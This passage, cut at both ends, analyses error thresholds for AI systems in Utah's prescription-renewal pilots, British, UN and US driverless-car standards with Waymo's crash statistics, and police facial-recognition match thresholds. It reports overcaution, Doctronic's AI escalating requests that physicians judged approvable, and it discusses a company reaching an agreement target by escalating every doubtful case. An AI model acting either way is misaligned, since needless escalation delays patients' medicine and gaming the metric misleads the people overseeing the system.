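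Legion's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric maintenance medicines, such as antidepressants. It has to escalate the case if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human.

### What 98% and 99% allow

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published a summary of Legion's terms. A physician must review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and agreement must be above 98%. Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards, and agreement must be above 99%. After that, reviewers check a random sample every month.

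In the first stage, physicians must agree with more than 98% of 250 renewals, so they can disagree with at most 4. In the second, they must agree with more than 99% of 1,000, so they can disagree with at most 9. A stricter limit for the second stage makes sense, because by then a bad renewal can reach the patient before a physician sees it.

The rule of three doesn't apply once there are disagreements, but the calculation behind it still gives a 95% confidence bound. For a system that barely passes the first stage:

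P(4 or fewer disagreements in 250, given p) = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3.6%

| | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement required | More than 98% | More than 99% |
| Disagreements allowed | 4 | 9 |
| Disagreements allowed, per thousand | 16 | 9 |
| Confidence bound after a bare pass, per thousand | 36 | 16 |
| Disagreements allowed if the bound itself had to meet the limit | 1 | 4 |

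Chance has a large effect on the first-stage result because the sample is only 250. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass about one time in eight, while a system with a true rate of 1% would fail about one time in nine. The second stage is a better test because its sample is four times as large.

The terms are unusually clear for an AI system because anyone with the monthly reports can count the disagreements. But the office's summary does not explain how the required rates of 98% and 99% were chosen, or whether an unnecessary escalation counts as a disagreement.

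### Doctronic's benchmarks

Doctronic's contract has almost the same stages as Legion's but no pass mark. Part 3C of Schedule B, the company's safety plan, requires physicians to review every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes out. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after it goes out, and then they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The plan lists "benchmarks" for each stage, including the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician, but it sets no numbers for them. The stated aim is "clinical equivalency" with physicians, but the plan doesn't define how close the AI has to come.

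The state nevertheless relied on these benchmarks when it defended the pilot. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce wrote that the office could modify or cancel the pilot "if safety benchmarks are not met" and that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the second stage. Because the benchmarks have no numbers, the office has to decide what counts as consistent after seeing the results. That may be reasonable for a first pilot, when nobody knew what agreement rate to expect. But the public has less to check that decision against than it had with the IDx-DR eye test, whose maker and the FDA set accuracy figures before the trial.

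### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the first physician to review a recommended renewal endorsed it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

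A second physician reviewed those cases and usually disagreed with the request for more information. If a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician endorsed it, the agreement rate rises to 97%. Physicians agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the other 31% overly cautious.

These percentages can be converted to the 250 decisions of Legion's first stage, which allows 4 disagreements:

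| How agreement is counted | Agreement rate | Disagreements per 250 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewals, first physician only | 91% | 22 or 23 |
| Recommended renewals, first or second physician | 97% | 7 or 8 |
| All requests, including escalations, first physician only | 85% | 38 |

Doctronic's system would have failed Legion's 98% rule on any of these counts. But adding a second physician removed two-thirds of the disagreements without any change to the AI. If a third physician had endorsed the AI's decision in two-thirds of the remaining cases, agreement would have reached 99%, enough to pass. A 98% rule therefore means little unless it specifies who has to agree and how many physicians the company may ask.

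The second physicians reviewed only the cases the first had not endorsed, so their reviews could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. They would probably have questioned some of the 91% that the first physicians endorsed if they had reviewed those too. Sending every case to two physicians and reporting how often both endorsed the renewal would avoid this problem, although the resulting figure would be below 91%.

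Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small. If it had been 250 requests, about 180 would have been recommended for renewal. Five disagreements among those 180 would give an agreement rate of 97%, but the true disagreement rate could still be nearly 6%.

### What a disagreement means

A physician who disagrees with a renewal hasn't necessarily prevented harm. The physicians in the 9% of cases had asked for more information, which is different from finding the medicine dangerous. Doctronic used a published scale of medical risk to rate its early disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. About three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office. This is reassuring about the pilot but weak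 evidence about the AI alone, since a physician had to authorise every renewal.

Agreement between the AI and a physician doesn't prove that a renewal was safe. The physicians judged whether each renewal was appropriate using the information the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't ask about a new symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a new illness, the AI and the physician could make the same mistake, and it would count as agreement. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office lists facts that a full health record may contain but a record of dispensed prescriptions does not, such as recent laboratory results, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder or a pregnancy. To find shared mistakes, reviewers would have to check decisions against full health records or track what happened to the patients.

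An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. Doctronic's original list of medicines included cetirizine, for allergies, and flecainide, for abnormal heart rhythms. Wrongly renewing flecainide could be far more dangerous than wrongly renewing cetirizine, but each would count as one disagreement. Utah dealt with severity mainly by restricting which medicines the AI could renew. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the office proposed removing flecainide. It also proposed that the AI ask about bleeding before renewing certain blood thinners and escalate if the patient reports any.

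In *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reported that physician reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. This is probably the best defence of the 91%. If two physicians agree on only about nine renewals in ten, a competent physician would almost certainly fail a test that required more than 98% agreement with a colleague. Physicians may disagree less about Legion's narrower range of medicines, but the state would need to measure how often they agree about those medicines to know whether 98% is a sensible limit.

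The agreement rate also depends on what is compared. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study of 500 telehealth visits, co-written by the company's two founders. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, while their treatment plans matched in 99.2%. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged that the AI had done better in 36.1% of them, so counting every mismatch as an AI error would have included cases in which they preferred the AI's performance.

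Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's recommendations in the Utah pilot, and the company has a commercial interest in a high agreement rate. The physicians saw each recommendation before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree than if they had decided first and compared answers later. They still questioned 9% of the recommended renewals. The office has since started an independent review.

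### Too much caution

Of every thousand requests, the AI escalated about 87 that physicians thought it could have approved. The patients in those cases may have had to wait longer for their medicine. The office wrote that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system and that it was not rushing to reduce the overcaution.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Unless the AI gets better at recognising which escalations are unnecessary, approving more requests will also renew more prescriptions that a physician would have stopped. Screening tests involve the same trade-off, because setting a test to raise fewer false alarms makes it miss more disease.

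If a minimum agreement rate counts only approved renewals, a company can reach 98% by escalating every doubtful case. The AI would then look very accurate while doing little of the work that justified the exemption. Limiting unnecessary escalations as well would prevent this.

### Comparison with ordinary renewals

Critics of the pilot objected that the AI could renew medicines without seeing a patient's full health record. The office replied in its memorandum by comparing the AI with existing ways of renewing prescriptions. A physician covering for a colleague often approves requests from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own records, without the prescriber's permission. Telehealth companies renew medicines for patients their clinicians have never met. Requiring Doctronic to obtain the full record would hold it to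 a standard that several of these practices don't meet.

The office also conceded that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist may remember the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. The pilot also covers long-term illness, for which a patient's history is most useful. As a compromise, the office recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and record the reason if they refuse. A strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

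The office thought the risk of missing records was modest because the list of medicines excluded those that need routine laboratory tests. But in the same memorandum it proposed requiring recent laboratory results for three blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure medicine. All four were on the list, so the exclusion was evidently less complete than the office assumed.

The office bases its case partly on benefits, citing an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, because people also stop taking medicines over cost or side effects. Three months into the pilot, the office had no robust evidence of how much patients benefited and planned to measure most outcomes in later stages.

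### Who had a say

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter dated 20 April that it had learned of the agreement with Doctronic only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that renewing a prescription requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses, and watch for side effects and drug interactions.

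The state refused the next day. It said the pilot was already operating safely because a physician was reviewing every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. It also objected that the board should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting. Alan Smith, a family physician who heads the board, said members had in effect been told "no, you don't have a say in it", according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The article also reports that a separate five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the programme.

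The state says several medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch and that it adopted many of their suggestions. But the state chose whom to consult, and the statutory board of physicians was not involved. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

The state's reply is convincing for the first stage, but it doesn't settle what should happen once the AI can renew medicines without a prior check. In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians acknowledged that physicians were reviewing renewals for now, but objected to any proposal to let AI approve them later without a physician's review at the time.

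The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Some experts think the system falls under the FDA's authority over AI that directly affects medical decisions.

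Patients must consent to using the system and can ask for a physician at any point, but it is less clear who would pay if a renewal harmed them. Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims over renewals. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said courts had not yet settled whether a company like Doctronic is responsible as a prescribing doctor would be, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI.

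### The pilots in late 2026

Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage about seven months after it began. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would check 10% of cases in the second stage, although the original contract requires physicians to review all decisions for the next 1,000 patients. If each patient had one renewal, a 10% sample would cover 100 decisions. Even if physicians agreed with all 100, the true disagreement rate could be 3%, so the sample could not show that the system met a 99% standard like Legion's.

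In October 2026 the state approved three more pilots, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The office also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test AI tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*). The new uses include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that outside evaluators would take part, which could address the weakness of having a company's own doctors assess its AI.

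*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic and Legion among the state's pilots on 9 October. Doctronic's original 12-month term was due to end on 24 October but could be extended once. The state has also asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

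## Driverless cars and the comparison with human drivers

Utah's officials defended AI prescription renewals by comparing them with the way physicians and pharmacists already renew prescriptions. British law and United Nations vehicle rules go further by making a human driver the standard a driverless car must meet. American federal regulators haven't yet set a standard for how well such a car must drive. Under any of these approaches, whether a car is judged good enough depends largely on which human driver it is compared with and which mistakes count.

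### Average, sober and careful drivers

The easiest human baseline to measure is the average crash rate, which is all the crashes in an area divided by all the miles people drive there. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a driverless car can have a lower rate and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. Suppose these impaired drivers cover 5% of the miles and have 30% of the injury crashes (these figures are invented). The other drivers then crash at 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or about 74%, of the average rate. A driverless car with 10% fewer injury crashes per mile than average would have about 22% more than the other drivers.

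British law already judges human drivers against the benchmark of a "careful and competent" driver, according to the government's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*. Such a driver is sober and drives well. The benchmark is hard to turn into a crash rate, because nobody records how many miles people drive carefully.

The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform in Britain, considered three standards for driverless cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much. The Commissions left the choice to ministers.

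### The British standard

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* says that a vehicle travels safely if it does so "to an acceptably safe standard". The Secretary of State for Transport must prepare a statement of principles for judging this. The principles must aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads in Great Britain than there would be without the vehicles. The minister must consult businesses, road users and road safety groups, and can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the first statement.

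The government published a draft statement for consultation in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Comments closed on 9 September, and the government plans to put the statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). In the comparison with human drivers, the government chose "equivalent to" over "higher than", mainly because nobody has defined a higher standard measurably and because going beyond the UN rules could delay the cars and the safety benefits it expects from them. Some respondents thought the standard was too low for machines that don't get tired.

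The government also considered a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It decided against one because Britain has no large driverless fleet to supply the data, human crash rates vary between types of road, and some police records are unreliable. Collision figures would also come too late, since the minister has to decide before the cars are in wide use.

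The British government's draft lists ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The government assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such a driver. Britain licenses people on the same basis, and this approach lets an examiner test a car before anyone is hurt. But an examiner can rely on a human candidate's ordinary understanding of the world. Software that passes the same test may still fail in a situation no person would find difficult.

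### The UN rules and American regulators

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first international rules for fully automated driving. The rules require automated driving systems to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. Manufacturers must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk, and they must report serious incidents once the cars are in use (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

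UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. But the United Nations' formal notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will then count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

The UN text gives no crash rate for a competent and careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept, and no method would be presumed better than the others. One company could then compare its car with crash data for a selected group of drivers, while another used a list of good driving behaviours. The EU AI Act similarly lets companies define their own accuracy thresholds, but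 under this proposal they would have to justify their choice against a stated human standard.

The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has no performance standard for driving software. It does compare the safety of vehicles when a company wants an exemption from the ordinary vehicle standards, for instance to sell a car without a steering wheel. One of the four grounds for an exemption is that the vehicle's overall safety is "at least equal to the overall safety level of nonexempt vehicles", according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). A driverless car that already meets the ordinary standards doesn't need an exemption, so it doesn't have to pass this test.

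In July 2026 NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. In *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, the law firm Baker Donelson interprets that decision as a move from design rules towards demonstrated safety. NHTSA is also funding a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first American performance standards for automated driving.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for driverless cars and can add restrictions to them. In November 2026 it added restrictions for reasons that had little to do with crash rates.

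### What 275 million miles would prove about deaths

Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.09 per 100 million miles. In 2016 researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are no worse. The method is the rule of three, with miles in place of trials. If r is the human death rate and m the number of miles, the chance of no deaths is:

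e^(−r × m) = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3.0 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A car exactly as safe as the average driver would have only a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and even one ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. Each death raises the distance required, to about 435 million miles after the first and about 578 million after the second.

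Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It covers millions of miles a week, so it presumably passed 275 million soon afterwards. But that threshold applies only if there were no deaths along the way, and it assumes that the national death rate is the right comparison. The national rate covers rural highways as well as city streets. If the death rate on the streets where Waymo operates were half the national rate, Waymo would need 550 million miles without a death.

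Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and combines deaths with serious injuries. It also points to a simulation based on real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That is encouraging, but a simulation of crashes caused by people can't include new kinds of crash caused by software.

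Another difficulty is that Waymo keeps updating its cars, and its figures combine every version since the service began. If regulators wanted 275 million miles from the current version alone, Waymo would have to start counting again after each update.

### Waymo's injury figures

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so Waymo's mileage is enough to say something about them. The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its percentages imply these counts:

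| Crashes to June 2026 | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

This difference is too large to be due to chance. If the human figure is treated as exact, the 183 injury crashes imply a reduction of 79% to 85%, at 95% confidence. The range for serious injuries and deaths is wider, about 85% to 99%, because it is based on only three crashes.

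The human baseline is less certain. Waymo started with police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and including only passenger vehicles. Because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, it gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It then raised the number of human injury crashes to allow for the 32% that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Some adjustment seems justified, since companies have to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury, but the 32% is a national estimate and reporting may differ between cities.

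Waymo did not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. Its cars also sometimes travel with nobody inside to be hurt. The airbag figures suggest that these empty trips explain little of the difference, because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in it.

The comparison is with the average driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a comparable rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. With the invented figures used earlier, an 82% reduction against the average driver would be a 76% reduction against a sober one. A car this much better than the average driver would therefore still be much better than a sober one, but a car only slightly better than average might not be better than a sober driver at all.

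Newer cars are another possible explanation, since they have better safety equipment than the average vehicle. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared injury claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference.

Before releasing each version of its software, Waymo decides whether the car is safe enough, using its own safety case and acceptance criteria. It doesn't use these crash figures to make that decision, but they show afterwards how well it turned out.

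### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group, published its own comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covering about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, almost the same as the company's own result, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

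The results for individual cities agree less well. The two columns measure different kinds of crash over different periods, but that hardly seems enough to explain San Francisco:

| | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

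The IIHS had little data for Austin. In Waymo's baseline for San Francisco, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the figure for Phoenix. Giving more weight to the busiest neighbourhoods may have raised that number a lot. If so, Waymo's best result depends partly on how well the company modelled the risk of particular streets.

The IIHS had to use judgement as well. Companies had reported trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, so the researchers decided which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes that all the companies had reported. That left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars, compared with about 200 expected of human drivers, a reduction of 68%. If the researchers had kept another 36 Waymo crashes, the reduction would have been 50%.

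The IIHS's strongest criticism was of the federal reporting system. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so the IIHS could count other companies' crashes but not calculate their crash rates. Its president, David Harkey, said the system wasn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. A regulator that wanted to enforce a human-driver standard would therefore depend on companies volunteering their mileage, and a company with a poor record has little reason to do so.

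### The cost of waiting

RAND also modelled whether to release driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people or wait years for much safer ones. According to Waymo's summary of the study, earlier release prevented more harm. For example, if 40,000 people a year die on a country's roads and driverless cars could take over a tenth of the driving, cars that were 10% safer than people would save 400 lives a year, and cars that were 90% safer would save 3,600. If the safer cars would arrive in five years either way, holding back the first ones until then would lead to 2,000 more deaths and bring no benefit.

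The conclusion depends on that last condition. Early release might bring the better cars sooner, because companies learn from driving on real roads. But it might also lead to a bad accident and a public backlash. In the example, if the backlash delayed the better cars by more than about seven and a half months, early release would cause more deaths than it prevented.

The argument also concerns total harm, which can fall even as the risk to a particular group rises. If human drivers in a city injured 1,000 people a year, including 10 road workers, and driverless cars would injure 180, including 30 road workers, then switching would cut injuries by 82% but triple the risk to road workers. Those workers would get little in return if they rarely used the cars, and they would face the added risk without having been asked to accept it.

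Waymo's figures for city streets show no such shift among the groups it reports separately. Its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than expected of human drivers, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes with injuries, with 88 compared to an expected 169. These made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. The figures don't show which vehicle hit which, so they can't settle whether Waymo's cars brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them.

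The figures also don't count road workers or emergency crews separately. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the agency had documented cars driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. A patient may die because a car blocked an ambulance, and the death would not appear in any crash statistic. NHTSA told developers to propose solutions but set no performance standard.

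A bill introduced in Congress would set some limits on this kind of failure. Companies would have to run an emergency hotline that responds within 30 seconds, and keep their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official notice. NHTSA would have two years to set minimum standards for how the cars support emergency workers. The British draft, which is broader, says driverless cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", but it doesn't define "disproportionate".

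RAND makes a convincing argument against keeping driverless cars off the road until they are nearly perfect. The argument is much weaker against requiring a company to fix one known hazard, because a regulator can restrict the cars where that hazard occurs and let them continue elsewhere.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the company's cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo cars had driven into active construction zones on 18 May, and restrictions and corrective measures followed. In November, three more entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic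 on Highway 280.

Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that its cars hit nothing (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also paused freeway driving elsewhere. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo had now stopped freeway rides in California twice that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

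The 82% reduction in injury crashes doesn't help much in judging the ban, because Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate result. The lack of injuries isn't strong evidence either. If each of the three cars on Highway 101 had an independent chance of hitting someone or something, three entries without a collision would be compatible with a collision rate of up to 63% per entry.

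Waymo's crashes probably weren't independent, which further weakens the evidence. When one person misreads a row of traffic cones, the next driver usually doesn't. Waymo's cars use the same software, so a road closure that confuses one may confuse every other car that reaches it. A driverless fleet could have the same average number of crashes as a human fleet but be much more likely to have many at once.

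The incursions also revealed a fault before it caused an injury. A regulator that looked only at injury rates would have had to wait until cars hit enough workers to raise the rate, and a few extra injuries might hardly change a rate calculated over hundreds of millions of miles. The DMV acted because the mistake had happened again after an attempt to correct it.

The best objection to the ban is that it may have made travel more dangerous overall. Some people who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will have ridden with a human driver instead. If Waymo is as much safer than human drivers on freeways as it seems to be on city streets, some of those people will be hurt in crashes that a Waymo would have avoided. Human drivers also enter work zones by mistake, and the DMV based its decision on Waymo's repeated entries without comparing how often Waymo and human drivers do so.

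On the evidence available in November, the ban still seems reasonable. No one had measured the benefit on freeways, while the hazard was known and remained after one round of corrections. The order was also narrow, since it did not affect Waymo's service on city streets. If Waymo had already shown a large reduction in freeway injuries, the DMV would have needed a stronger case, perhaps including an estimate of how many workers the cars would probably hit.

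British ministers will be able to act on similar grounds once the relevant part of the 2024 Act is in force. They may suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation over a single traffic infraction, even if no one was hurt. The draft principles mention roadworks and instructions from the emergency services. A car could therefore crash far less often than a careful and competent driver and still lose its authorisation for driving through a road closure.

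California's ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective action", according to KQED. The DMV could turn that into an acceptable error rate by limiting the share of closures that the cars wrongly enter. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake to show, at 95% confidence, that its cars enter fewer than one closure in a thousand. It could stage or simulate many of these encounters, as long as they included the unusual layouts that real road crews set up.

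## Police facial recognition and the choice of match threshold

Police forces that use live facial recognition can change how often it makes mistakes by adjusting the match threshold. A camera films people in the street, and software compares each face with a watchlist of photographs of people the police are looking for, giving each comparison a similarity score. If a score exceeds the threshold, the software alerts an officer, who compares the two images and decides whether to stop the person.

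With a higher threshold, fewer innocent people set off an alert, but the software misses more of the people on the watchlist, because sunglasses or a bad angle can give even a correct match a low score. No British law specifies where to set the threshold.

### The 2023 test

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested NEC's NeoFace software for London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police, which were both using it. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, describes how about 400 people, mostly actors and extras, walked through the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. The researchers later compared the video with 178,000 custody photographs. This set was far larger than any watchlist the police had used, but it produced enough false alerts to count.

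The false alert rate is roughly proportional to the length of the watchlist, since every extra photograph is another chance of a wrong match. The NPL therefore scaled its results down to a list of 10,000, close to the size the Met had used, and one of 1,000, more typical of South Wales:

| Match threshold | People on the list recognised | False alert rate, list of 10,000 | False alert rate, list of 1,000 |
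|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | under 0.004% | under 0.001% |
| 0.62 | 82% | under 0.004% | under 0.001% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.014% | 0.002% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.027% | 0.003% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 0.065% | 0.007% |

The NPL also tested NEC's default threshold of 0.60, with looser rules about which faces the software should process. The software recognised 89% of the people on the list, and gave a false alert for about 1 in 6,000 passers-by with the longer list and 1 in 60,000 with the shorter one. An earlier version of NeoFace had recognised 72% and given a false alert for about 1 in 1,000. Better software can therefore reduce both kinds of error at once, which moving the threshold can't do.

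The 1 in 6,000 figure is based on 12 false alerts, caused by only seven people, in about 4,000 walks past the cameras. At a threshold of 0.64 there were no false alerts. By the rule of three, the rate on a list of 10,000 could still be as high as 3 ÷ 4,000 ÷ 17.8, or about 0.004%. Even this upper bound is too low, because the same 400 or so people walked past about ten times each, and a person who resembles someone on the list on one walk will probably do so on the next.

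### A crowd of 100,000

Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and 10 of them are on a watchlist of 10,000. At the setting with a false alert rate of 1 in 6,000:

- False alerts: 99,990 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 17
- True alerts: 10 × 0.89 ≈ 9
- Share of alerts that are wrong: 17 ÷ 26 ≈ 65%

Police forces generally quote false alerts as a share of everyone who walked past, while critics generally quote them as a share of all alerts. The 17 false alerts here are 0.017% of the people who walked past and 65% of the alerts. The police figure is the relevant one for somebody deciding whether to walk down the street. An officer who has just received an alert needs the critics' figure, because it means the person on the screen is probably not the one on the list.

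The critics' figure also depends on how many people in the crowd are wanted. With 100 wanted people, the software would give about 89 true alerts and the same 17 false ones, so only 16% of alerts would be wrong. A force can therefore lower this figure without changing the software, by using the cameras where it has good reason to expect people on its list.

Changing the threshold has the following effect on the original crowd, with the stricter rules about which faces to process:

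| Match threshold | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 7.9 | up to 4 | up to 34% |
| 0.60 | 8.5 | 14 | 62% |
| 0.56 | 9.4 | 65 | 87% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 would produce 51 more false alerts and 0.9 more true ones, or nearly 60 innocent people flagged for each extra wanted person recognised. That might be acceptable for finding a murderer, but hardly for finding a shoplifter. A force that uses one threshold for a watchlist of both serious and minor offenders accepts the same trade-off for both.

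### Differences between ethnic groups

Lower thresholds also made the errors less equal. At 0.56, against the full set of 178,000 photographs, 22 of the 111 Black participants set off at least one false alert, compared with 8 of 98 Asian participants and 3 of 170 White ones. The NPL used still photographs of the participants to estimate the rates for a watchlist of 10,000 that reflects whom the Met arrests:

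| | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 920 |
| Black men | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Asian men | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Asian women | below 1 in 10,000 | below 1 in 10,000 |
| White men | below 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,800 |
| White women | below 1 in 10,000 | below 1 in 10,000 |

Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above "where operationally possible", and concluded that the software treated ethnic groups equitably at that level. Under the NPL's criteria, a system is equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. This rule is easier to satisfy with a small test than a large one, because chance can explain more of the difference.

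All seven people who set off false alerts at 0.60 with the looser face rules were Asian or Black. White participants made 45% of the walks, so if false alerts had been equally likely for everyone, the chance that none of the seven would be White was 0.55⁷, or about 1.5%. (This somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because the comparison was chosen after the result was known.) The software also recognised Black women on the list 83% of the time, compared with 90% for everyone else, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The safest reading is that any differences at 0.60 are small in absolute terms, but the test was too small to rule them out.

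A group's false alert rate also depends on who is on the watchlist. Wrong matches usually involve two people of the same sex and ethnicity, so a group with many faces on the list will tend to have more false alerts. On a list of 1,000 that reflects arrests in South Wales, White men had the highest estimated rate at a threshold of 0.56, about 1 in 32,000.

Big Brother Watch (2023), a British civil liberties group, responded that the NPL had confirmed significant race and sex biases and had left it to the police to choose settings that reduce them. The police's handling of a different system the following year suggests that this worry was reasonable.

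### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

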